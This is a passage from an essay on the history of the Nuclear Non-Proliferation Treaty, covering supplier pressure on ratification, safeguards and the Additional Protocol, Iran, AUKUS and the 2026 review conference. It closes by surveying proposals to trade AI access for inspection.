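Soviet pressure may have mattered more. In 1968 Moscow and Bonn were discussing declarations renouncing the use of force. The Soviet draft included a West German promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but Moscow offered to drop it if West Germany joined the NPT, according to the U.S. State Department history. Bonn thought the offer too dangerous at the time. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, and signing removed one obstacle.

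The West German government also wanted to be sure of American protection. Georg Duckwitz, a senior Foreign Ministry official, pointed out in February 1968 that members could leave NATO from 1969, while the NPT would last 25 years. He wanted the US president to declare that American nuclear and conventional forces would stay ready to defend Europe. Washington would not promise this, but it replied that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify leaving the NPT. The alliance therefore made joining possible, though West Germany had the same protection throughout the years it delayed.

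The wish for assurance about rivals' nuclear activities explains less than one might expect. East Germany had offered to accept the Agency's inspectors if it could join the Agency. In April 1968 the West German embassy told Washington that Bonn would rather do without inspections in East Germany than accept its membership. Bonn was more worried about giving East Germany international recognition than about what might be happening in East German nuclear plants.

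Technology and inspection terms better explain why West Germany accepted. The historian John Krige found that Washington supported West Germany's centrifuge project with Britain and the Netherlands partly because it expected this to make a West German signature more likely. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reports this finding in its reviews of new historical work. The West German parliament approved the treaty after Euratom had signed its agreement with the Agency and before the Indian nuclear test of May 1974, so neither the test nor the pressure that followed it can have decided the vote.

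### Nixon advises Japan to wait

In January 1972 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked Nixon whether Japan should ratify the treaty. Sato said that only a fairly technical question about inspections was holding up ratification. If he was right, we would expect Japan to have ratified soon after November 1973.

According to the American minutes that O'Mahoney quotes, Nixon answered that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned". He asked Sato to forget the remark, but then returned to the argument that Japan would be stronger if possible opponents had cause to worry. He evidently had China in mind. In February 1973, his adviser Henry Kissinger told Sato that this was still American policy and that he should ignore anyone who said otherwise. Meanwhile, the State Department was urging Kissinger to publicly support ratification.

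For more than a year, the most senior officials of the United States, Japan's protector, secretly advised Japan not to hurry to ratify the treaty. The advice leaked, and Japanese opponents of the treaty used it. In September 1974 Masahiro Nishibori, a Japanese diplomat, told American officials that the few ruling-party politicians against ratification based their case largely on the claim that the United States did not want it.

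### India's test and the threat to supplies

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. O'Mahoney used American cables, records of conversations and transcripts of Kissinger's staff meetings to trace how the test affected three governments that had signed the treaty but not ratified it. He argues that the test first made ratification less likely, because it encouraged people who wanted to keep the option of a bomb, but then made it more likely, because it led the United States and Canada to use their control over supplies.

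Five days after the test, Kissinger ordered a review of American policy on the treaty. At a meeting on 8 August he said he doubted that pressure would work. Fred Iklé, the director of ACDA, replied that Italy and Japan were close to a decision. When asked which signatories the strategy was meant to bring to ratification, he said "Primarily Italy".

In Italy, the 1973 safeguards agreement had removed the main obstacle to ratification, but the Indian test set off a long argument in parliament and the press. Roberto Gaja, by then the most senior official in the Foreign Ministry, and Roberto Ducci, its director of political affairs, wanted to delay or avoid ratification. In May 1974 Ducci said he had seen no sign that a delay would affect deliveries of American nuclear fuel.

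American officials pressed Italy to ratify the treaty. After the oil embargo of 1973, the Italian state power company wanted American credits for a large nuclear programme, including four power stations. In January 1975 Iklé warned an Italian diplomat that if Italy did not ratify, Congress might intervene, and both nuclear cooperation and credits would suffer. Canada was blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March. The Canadians promised only to consider Italy's request for uranium seriously once Italy had ratified both the treaty and the safeguards agreement.

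Italy then asked for a waiver so that Euratom's agreement with the Agency could apply to Italy without Italy joining the treaty. This would have satisfied the inspection requirements in its fuel contracts. So by early 1975 the Italian government was willing to accept the Agency's inspectors to keep its fuel, but some officials still hoped to avoid the rest of the treaty. Italy's partners told it that the safeguards agreement could not take effect until all the states concerned had joined the NPT.

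The Italian Senate voted for the treaty on 23 April 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained to Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that Western uranium suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". Gaja, who had resisted to the end, became ambassador in Washington that summer. At his first meeting there, he made sure that the United States would not cut off Italy's supply of enriched uranium.

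The Japanese government had similar worries about fuel. According to an internal Foreign Ministry paper from August 1974, American contracts for enriching uranium had since 1971 allowed Washington to end them if they conflicted with its duties under the NPT. The nuclear industry thought joining the treaty would make supplies more secure. Opponents replied that Japan would get its fuel anyway.

Washington had unintentionally helped Japanese opponents of ratification by offering reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, which had not ratified the treaty either. The offers stopped being a good argument against ratification once Congress objected and the administration demanded inspection of all nuclear facilities in both countries. Suppliers were also tightening their export rules, and met in London in November 1975 to coordinate them. In September 1975 Kissinger, who had reversed his earlier advice,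 told the Japanese government that ratification would simplify American exports of some nuclear materials and equipment. A government representative told a committee of the Japanese parliament that staying out of the treaty would harm the country's nuclear power industry.

South Korea received the clearest threat, from Canada. In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet decided not to sell South Korea a power reactor unless it ratified the treaty, and the foreign minister put this in a letter on 6 January 1975. On 23 January South Korean ministers agreed to recommend ratification. A US Senate resolution threatening to hold up a loan for another reactor, which several scholars had credited for the ratification, was not introduced until 7 March. South Korea ratified in April but kept working secretly towards a bomb until December 1976.

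### How much the cables prove

The sequence of events in South Korea is good evidence that the reactor sale decided the matter. Moro's explanation is also strong evidence for Italy, because he gave it to one of his own ambassadors rather than to an American. He may have found it convenient to blame suppliers for a decision that some of his officials disliked, but the attempt to obtain a waiver shows that the fear of losing supplies was real.

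The evidence on Japan is more ambiguous. Much of it consists of what Japanese officials told American diplomats. Nishibori wanted the treaty ratified and hoped President Ford would speak in its favour, so he had reason to exaggerate how much American opinion mattered. O'Mahoney accepts that Japan's talks with the Agency mattered too. Those talks continued until early 1977, so the inspection terms and the new fear about supplies were influencing the government at the same time.

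The argument also doesn't apply to every late ratification. The Dutch and West German parliaments had both approved the treaty before the test, and American strategy papers mentioned the two countries only as possible help in persuading Italy. Since the five Euratom states ratified together, pressure on Italy may have affected the date for all of them, but that doesn't mean it persuaded the other four governments to ratify.

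Another difficulty is that the suppliers never had to carry out their threats against these three states. In a statistical study of nuclear cooperation agreements, Matthew Fuhrmann found that joining the NPT made a state no more likely to get one, and perhaps less likely. O'Mahoney replies that the states most afraid of losing their supplies would ratify before anyone cut them off, so the threat could work without showing up in the data. This is plausible but hard to test without a state that defied a credible threat. India comes closest, since Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with it after its nuclear test and India still did not join the NPT.

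Gibbons (*Supply to Deny*, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from case studies of government decisions. After 1974, most of the main suppliers made assistance conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and she finds that this persuaded states to join the NPT. If she and O'Mahoney are right, control over supplies became much more effective several years after the treaty's text was finished.

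### Sweden and Switzerland

Sweden belonged to no alliance and had considered building its own bomb, but it signed in August 1968 and ratified in January 1970, without waiting for better inspection terms. Its parliament had already given up the nuclear weapons option in 1968, so Sweden gave up little more by promising in the treaty not to build them.

In March 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered states without allies something in place of an alliance. They proposed a Security Council resolution promising action if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. State Department history, the Swedish representative saw political value in the superpowers working together, but remarked that the mountain had laboured and brought forth a mouse. The resolution probably did little to win Sweden over. Sweden was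 also less alone than its official neutrality suggested, because its defence planners privately counted on Western help in a war.

Sweden's long campaign for disarmament seems to explain its decision to join the treaty better than its need for fuel does. It had won changes to the articles on disarmament and review conferences, and it would have found it awkward to reject the result. Sweden was buying American enriched uranium for its new power reactors, but it joined years before suppliers began to make threats, at a time when Nixon had forbidden his officials to push countries to join.

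Switzerland was more cautious. It signed the day before West Germany but ratified only in March 1977, after West Germany, Italy and Japan. A small official committee kept studying the possibility of Swiss nuclear weapons until 1988. Inspection terms, fuel and the example of larger competitors could each explain the delay, but we can't tell from the dates alone which mattered most.

### India and Brazil

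India wanted nuclear technology as much as any state that joined, and it had obtained a good deal of it before the treaty existed. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it in 1956, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The reactor produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

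Canada tried using its position as a supplier to press India long before it did the same in Rome and Seoul. In late 1967 its high commissioner warned Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, that staying out of the treaty might damage relations between the two countries. Sarabhai reacted angrily, the British thought it a bad moment for heavy pressure, and by March 1968 ACDA was advising against any more. Canada's warning was vague, and India could still hope to buy elsewhere. The threats of 1975 were more specific, and by then other suppliers were tightening their terms too.

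The threat from China, India's main rival, better explains India's refusal. China had tested a bomb in 1964, opposed the treaty and would keep its weapons even if it joined. Sarabhai objected that the treaty left China free to build up its forces and gave India no assurance of support. Washington conceded that "absolute security against such a threat is unattainable", but argued that India's best hope was disarmament and international cooperation. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the Canadians that she saw no advantage for India in the treaty, and she did not believe in the superpowers' security assurances. The American embassy nevertheless thought the cabinet's decision on 18 April 1968 not to sign rested entirely on domestic politics.

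Brazil had a defence pact with the United States and still refused. Its government complained about China's absence and about sacrifices that only the non-nuclear states had to make. It also wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, to which Dean Rusk replied that it was hard to see how a device that could move a mountain differed from one that could remove a city. In May 1968 a Brazilian ambassador told American officials that his country's National Security Council did not want a 25-year technological freeze.

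The refusal did not cut Brazil off from technology either. In June 1975, weeks after ratifying the NPT, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil power reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology. Gavin and colleagues note that West Germany's motives were commercial. A state outside the treaty could thus get technology that the United States was refusing to many of the treaty's members. Access to technology can explain why West Germany or Japan insisted on Article IV, but it is a poor explanation of why states in general joined.

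Brazil eventually accepted inspection by another route. Brazil and Argentina, neighbours and nuclear rivals, built trust by opening their programmes to each other, and in 1991 they agreed to let the Agency inspect all their nuclear material. Egypt lacked such assurance about Israel, so although it signed the NPT in 1968, it did not ratify until 1981, with Israel still outside the treaty. Assurance about rivals therefore explains the decisions of India and Egypt and Brazil's later decision quite well, but it explains little about Sweden or Italy.

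Australia shows that a government could have this concern and still want a bomb. It had an American alliance and no nuclear-armed neighbour, but in April 1968 its officials asked the Americans how far the treaty would let them go towards a weapon. They did not want to be behind India or Japan if either suddenly withdrew. The Americans answered that Australia could enrich uranium and stockpile fissionable material under safeguards, but could not build a prototype. Being allowed to come so close to a weapon made it easier for a doubtful government to join.

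### Superpower collusion

The cases differ so much that one cause is unlikely to explain them all. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that enforcement and voluntary consent supported each other. In their account, the superpowers had to coerce some states into staying non-nuclear, and could do so only by working together. Coercion takes substantial resources, so they could use it only if most other states complied willingly, in return for benefits under a "grand bargain".

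The theory also implies that a state is more willing to give up the bomb if it expects superpower pressure to stop its rivals from getting one, as Hal Brands notes in his review in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. India did not expect this, because its rival already had a bomb and the treaty accepted that.

Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that earlier proliferation had caused inside the superpowers' alliances, such as France's quarrel with NATO and China's split with the Soviet Union. They looked for evidence of it in the treaty negotiations and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. The negotiations between Foster and Roshchin over Article III fit the theory well. The Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti objects in the same forum that the theory leaves out much of the Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet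 fear of West Germany and to the growing balance between the superpowers' arsenals, which he says forced both powers to stabilise Europe. He argues that they put larger strategic aims ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the negotiation of the treaty better than it explains the years when the reluctant allies ratified it. Nixon's advice to Sato, for example, shows that he was willing to weaken the treaty in order to worry China. Canada also fits the theory poorly, because it was neither a superpower nor a nuclear-weapon state but put more direct pressure on Italy and South Korea than Washington did.

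### Was there a "grand bargain" in 1968?

Diplomats commonly describe the NPT as an exchange in which the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb and accepted inspection, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and negotiate on disarmament. Some historians think the superpowers largely imposed the treaty, and that later governments reinterpreted it as a bargain.

The idea of an exchange is older than the treaty. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Brazil quoted this standard in April 1968 when it complained that the draft treaty did not meet it. Washington made a similar argument in February 1968, when it was trying to win India over. According to the U.S. State Department history, it told the Indian government that the disarmament talks required by Article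 VI were there to offset what states without the bomb were giving up. American diplomats had every reason to make the balance sound fair, but they could hardly have used the argument if nobody at the time had thought in those terms.

Goldschmidt also says the poorer countries hoped for disarmament, security promises and real technical help in exchange for giving up the bomb. He was writing in 1980, when governments were already quarrelling over what Article IV allowed. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* goes further and argues that most of the treaty's framers believed the superpowers' arms race might push other states to build weapons. If so, they saw disarmament as part of preventing proliferation as well as a concession to states that gave up the bomb.

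The argument that the treaty was not a bargain rests mostly on what its drafters refused to include. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes that the American and Soviet negotiators would not make non-proliferation and disarmament conditional on each other, because they feared that this would block progress on both. They rejected demands for particular disarmament steps, and Article VI requires only negotiations. Dane Swango makes a similar argument about technology. After studying American documents, he found no shared understanding during the negotiations that the United States was trading nuclear assistance for promises not to build weapons. In his view, Article IV placed little burden on Washington, which continued to decide whom to help according to its wider interests.

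The drafting history establishes that the treaty gives a state no legal right to suspend inspections because disarmament has stalled or a reactor sale has fallen through. Swango's evidence is less decisive about the politics. A concession can matter to the side that receives it even if the other side gives up little, and American files are a poor guide to what the West German government, which had insisted on freedom to use nuclear energy peacefully, thought it was getting.

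Not every government that demanded an exchange wanted one. Matthew Harries, in a 2015 paper for Chatham House, observes that some of the states that pressed hardest for disarmament had nuclear ambitions of their own. By demanding terms that the superpowers would never accept, such a state could give itself a respectable reason for staying out of the treaty.

William Walker's *International nuclear order* defends the treaty's "essential contractual nature" against critics. Jonathan Hunt's dissertation, *Into the bargain*, takes a middle position that fits the evidence on Article III better. It rejects accounts that explain the treaty only by superpower dominance or détente, and argues that states without nuclear weapons wrote some of their own preferences into a treaty that still ranked them below the nuclear-armed states. Hunt's later book, *The Nuclear Club*, puts more emphasis on this ranking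 and credits the treaty's success to a lasting hierarchy among nations.

The states with the most to inspect bargained for more specific terms on Article III than the phrase "grand bargain" suggests. West Germany and Japan won limits on inspectors and freedom to make their own nuclear fuel. They had little prospect of winning disarmament by the nuclear powers, and other issues delayed their ratification longer. In 1968 Italy asked for a guaranteed fuel supply in return for joining, but did not get it. It joined in 1975 because it feared losing its existing supply.

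## Has each side kept its part?

Italy ratified the treaty in May 1975 to protect its uranium supply, but in January 1977 Canada stopped shipping uranium to the European Community. Canada wanted a veto over the reprocessing and high enrichment of its uranium, which the treaty did not require. It cut off Japan too, less than seven months after Japan ratified. Deliveries resumed about a year later, once the buyers agreed to new terms.

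Japan had a second dispute that year, with Washington, over the reprocessing plant it had built at Tokai. Nobody had accused Japan of breaking the treaty, but the spent fuel came from the United States, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. President Carter had just given up commercial reprocessing at home and did not want to consent. In September 1977, after months of talks, the two governments agreed to let the plant run on a limited basis for two years.

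### New conditions of supply

Early in 1978 fifteen exporting states, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common guidelines. They included France, which was still outside the treaty. Buyers had to rule out nuclear explosives and accept safeguards on what they imported. The exporters also promised each other restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even if the plants would be inspected.

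American law went further. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, a non-nuclear state could import American reactors or fuel only if all its peaceful nuclear activities were under safeguards. The act also directed the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that nobody could reprocess American fuel without American consent. Euratom refused to give the United States that veto, and successive presidents issued annual waivers so that fuel exports to it could continue until a new agreement was reached in the mid-1990s. India refused full safeguards and lost its American fuel supply, which France took over in 1982.

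Developing countries complained that the suppliers were narrowing Article IV after the treaty had been signed. The complaint is weak legally, because the article never obliged anyone to sell a particular technology, but it is stronger as a complaint about good faith. West Germany, Japan and Italy had joined on the understanding that whatever the treaty did not prohibit was allowed. All three were then among the fifteen exporters that agreed to withhold some of the permitted technology from other countries, and none of the fifteen was a developing country.

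One new condition helped treaty members. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the American rule and required every non-nuclear buyer to accept full safeguards, so a state could no longer get lighter inspection by staying outside the treaty. But in 2008, at Washington's request, the group made an exception for India, which let it buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and its uninspected military plants. For a country that had given up the bomb in return for access, the exception is a more serious grievance than any rule about enrichment.

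Washington has also treated its partners differently from one another. The United Arab Emirates promised in its 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich or reprocess. In November 2025 the United States announced support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which had secretly worked towards a bomb in the 1970s.

The argument over Article IV resurfaced at the treaty's Review Conference in New York in May 2026. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) covers one committee session on peaceful uses. Britain, a founder of Urenco, said the treaty "does not confer a standalone right to uranium enrichment" or reprocessing. Iran replied that the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so enrichment to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors need, is not in itself illegal. China called for an end to "excessively restrictive and discriminatory"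 export controls. Cameroon wanted suppliers that limit the right to peaceful use to justify their measures under the treaty and submit them to periodic review by all members.

Canada, Norway and Japan defended the controls. Japan's delegate argued that they prevent proliferation, build trust and so make peaceful trade easier. Japan was subject to such controls in the 1970s, but it now exports nuclear technology.

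### What the Agency hands out

Article IV also promised cooperation through international organisations, and most of that goes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. In 2024 the IAEA supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed, with total resources of €135.4 million. That averages about €900,000 each, a very small fraction of the price of a power reactor. The largest share of the work was in health and nutrition, followed by food and agriculture.

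Governments pay for this voluntarily. The target for the main fund in 2024 was €96 million. Of the IAEA's 177 members, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Cameroon asked the conference for funding that was "predictable and assured" and free of political conditions.

The programme isn't a reward for joining the NPT either, since it is open to any member of the Agency. India has never joined the treaty, yet its ambassador spoke for the developing countries when they commented on the Agency's annual report in June 2026 (Group of 77 and China, *Statement of the G-77 and China*, 2026).

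### Did civil assistance spread the bomb?

If civil help makes weapons programmes more likely, the suppliers had a good reason to hold some of it back. Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. After controlling for wealth, rivals, alliances and NPT membership, he found that states that had received more agreements were more likely to later start a weapons programme, especially if they were often involved in military disputes. He argues that civil projects train people and lower the cost of a bomb, so leaders are more tempted when a threat appears.

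In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow sorted the Agency's technical cooperation projects by subject and found that states receiving more help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for an organisation that also has to detect weapons programmes, but fuel-cycle projects are now a small part of its aid. The finding does not extend to projects such as cancer clinics or campaigns against crop pests.

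In both studies, the interest in weapons may have come before the aid, because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training. Fuhrmann also counted agreements rather than deliveries, and many of the agreements led to very little. Matthew Kroenig, in other work, found that the danger came from sensitive help such as enrichment and reprocessing technology, not from civil cooperation in general. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that states with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He reasoned that they have more of the skills, but others are more likely to notice a weapons effort, and they have more to lose from sanctions.

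The case for restricting enrichment and reprocessing is therefore fairly strong, and much stronger than the case for restricting ordinary reactors. The suppliers made roughly the same distinction decades before this research existed.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place each time. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the Agency far wider powers in Iraq, and inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme employing thousands of people. Some of its laboratories were at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors previously had no right to enter.

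Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method from the Second World War that outsiders thought obsolete. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The plants had produced very little enriched uranium by then but were growing.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared French and Soviet reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found all of it. If Iraq had removed it after that, they would have noticed at the next visit, though possibly too late to prevent a bomb. The bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work.

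A state can therefore account honestly for its declared material and still run a bomb programme. The Karlsruhe scientists had accepted that risk in 1968. But keeping civil material in civil use is enough to prevent a bomb only if the state cannot obtain other material, and Iraq was making its own.

### The Additional Protocol

The Agency could fix part of the problem under its existing authority. Its Board confirmed in 1992 that special inspections could cover undeclared places. When the Agency asked for one in North Korea the next year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

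For the rest, the Agency needed governments' consent. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state adds to its safeguards agreement. It changes three things:

- The state reports on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories making centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can ask to see any of these places, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already visiting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.
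- They can take swabs at these places, because tiny particles of uranium or plutonium reveal past work even after a thorough cleaning.

A state can still cover equipment and restrict access to protect commercial secrets.

The protocol is voluntary because Article III requires an agreement with the Agency but does not specify its contents. By 1997 most members had agreements based on the 1971 model, and neither the Board nor a majority of other states could add duties to them. Amending the treaty would need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states and every NPT member on the Agency's Board. More than 140 states now have protocols in force, but others, including Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, have refused. Brazil objects to taking on more obligations while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals, and Egypt points to Israel.

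Japan brought its protocol into force in 1999, and Euratom's members did so in 2004. These governments had fought to limit inspectors to a few strategic points. In exchange for accepting the protocol, they get fewer routine inspections once the Agency is satisfied that they have no undeclared material.

Inspectors now also use much more than the accounts. In 2025 the Agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

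### Iran since June 2025

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol for about two years, and again from 2016 to 2021 under its agreement with six powers. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board found that Iran had breached its ordinary safeguards agreement, for the second time in twenty years. The finding mainly concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. Iran's usual answer, that inspectors had never found diversion of its declared uranium, was therefore irrelevant, as it would have been in Iraq.

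On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors have still not seen the plant. The Agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

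The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and that nuclear facilities came under attack again. In the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station.

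The bombing wrecked Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but Iran has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The Agency estimated in June 2025 that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which by the Agency's yardstick would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that nothing technical prevents a visit. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

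Iran is still a member of the treaty, and its safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it shut inspectors out because it has been attacked, so by the text it is failing to do its part. But Najafi's complaint raises a problem that Article III does not address. At the New York conference, Iran argued that the treaty rests on an assurance that nobody will attack peaceful plants. The treaty contains no such promise, and Israel, which is not a member, had already bombed an inspected Iraqi reactor in 1981. A government that tells inspectors where its plants are has to trust that the information will not help an enemy. That trust is harder to ask of Iran after two wars in nine months, or of any other government that fears being attacked.

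Good behaviour has not kept civil plants safe either. The IAEA (2026) reported that on 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation and left the United Arab Emirates' Barakah power station needing diesel generators.

### Fuel for submarines

The United States acknowledged in March 1968 that a non-nuclear state could use the treaty's submarine exception to remove uranium from safeguards and power a warship with it, but no such state did so for half a century.

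Australia plans to be the first non-nuclear state to operate nuclear-powered submarines. Under AUKUS, a pact with the United States and Britain announced in 2021, it plans to buy American submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own to a British design. The reactors run on weapon-grade uranium. A fuel factory must account for its material to within kilograms, but a submarine can carry enough for several bombs and spend months at sea, where inspectors cannot follow it.

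The partners have tried to limit the risk. Australia will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for them. Australia would need a plant to turn the fuel into a weapon, and inspectors can look for one under its Additional Protocol. Australia is also negotiating a special arrangement with the Agency.

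Australia itself is therefore a small worry, but the precedent is a larger one because a less trusted government could ask for the same exemption and enrich the fuel at home. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine of its own design, the United States approved South Korean plans for one in late 2025, and Iran told the Agency in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs nonetheless calls AUKUS a violation of the treaty in its *Iran General Statement at the NPT Review Conference* (2026). That goes too far, because the drafters knowingly left the gap. It is easier to argue that two nuclear-weapon states are using an exemption they would not want others to use.

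### Disarmament and the 2026 conference

The nuclear-weapon states' main duty, under Article VI, is to negotiate on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow made large cuts around the end of the Cold War. The record is better than the non-nuclear states' complaints suggest, but most of the progress is more than twenty years old.

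Recent developments point away from disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired. China's arsenal has grown several-fold in about fifteen years, according to Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*. Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, proposed talks among all five nuclear-weapon states. China replied that the United States was trying to shift its own responsibility onto others. Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, and both Russia and China complained that the United States had not taken up the offer. Each government can describe its position as good faith because the treaty's disarmament obligation has no deadline and no inspectors.

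The 2026 review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a line in the draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

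It might have failed anyway. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points to disputes over North Korea and Ukraine that were close to breaking out.

By then the draft contained little on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled in public but worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the provisions that were removed or weakened, including those on no first use, a successor to New START, and a halt to producing material for weapons. The text also lost the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. An earlier draft had urged them to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war. The day before the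 conference closed, Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) noted that the third revision asked them only to "explore voluntary measures".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if they did not keep their own. So far the other states have mostly kept theirs. North Korea is the only member to have left the treaty, and none of the states that bargained over Article III in the 1960s has stopped admitting inspectors because of the lack of disarmament.

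The draft contained one small step towards equal scrutiny. Each nuclear-weapon state would have reported on its arsenal and policies at the next conference and answered questions other members had sent in advance. When the main text failed, the United States proposed adopting this part separately, and Japan agreed. Russia and China objected to adopting one part without the rest, as did Iran, according to Chatham House. The next Review Conference is in 2031.

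## What trades of access for inspection have been proposed or made for AI?

The NPT has become a model for people who want to govern artificial intelligence. They usually propose that countries ahead in AI share some of it, and that countries behind accept limits and checks in return. Governments have so far done something narrower. The United States sells AI chips on conditions, and in June 2026 it also began deciding who could use some of the most powerful American models.

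Developers train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and call this processing power "compute". A finished model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Chips are much easier to count than copied files, so several of the proposals start with chips.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear arms control

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) used game theory to examine when a trade of access for inspection would last. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) studied how inspectors might check AI chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) took Eisenhower's 1953 speech as the model for an AI agreement led by the United States and its allies. In July 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, made a more limited proposal for the Gulf states.

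| Proposal | Who is checked | By whom | What is checked | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | The country that is behind | The leading country, if it can | Whether it is secretly racing | Some of the leader's discoveries |
| Baker | Data centres with thousands of AI chips | Inspectors under a treaty | The chips, and monitoring mechanisms built into them | The same restraint from others |
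| O'Keefe | Every member state | An international body and other members | Whether national rules meet common safety standards | Access to models, computing capacity, training or cash |
| CNAS | The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Not specified | Security, and that neither overtakes the American lead in compute | Help with building data centres |

In Stafford and Trager's model, two countries do research over many periods. Ordinary discoveries benefit the country that makes them, but a new technology can also go wrong and hurt both. The first country to build "transformative AI" wins a large prize, since the technology could let it dominate the other. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops its own research.

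Offering the laggard money instead can fail. The leader would keep pulling ahead until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing again just before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, so neither side agrees to the deal. But if the leader hands over an old discovery each time it makes a new one, the gap stays the same and the laggard can still threaten to race.

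According to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, when the prize is large, the gap between leader and laggard sometimes has to be neither too big nor too small for the leader to share. A laggard that is too far behind cannot compel the leader to share anything.

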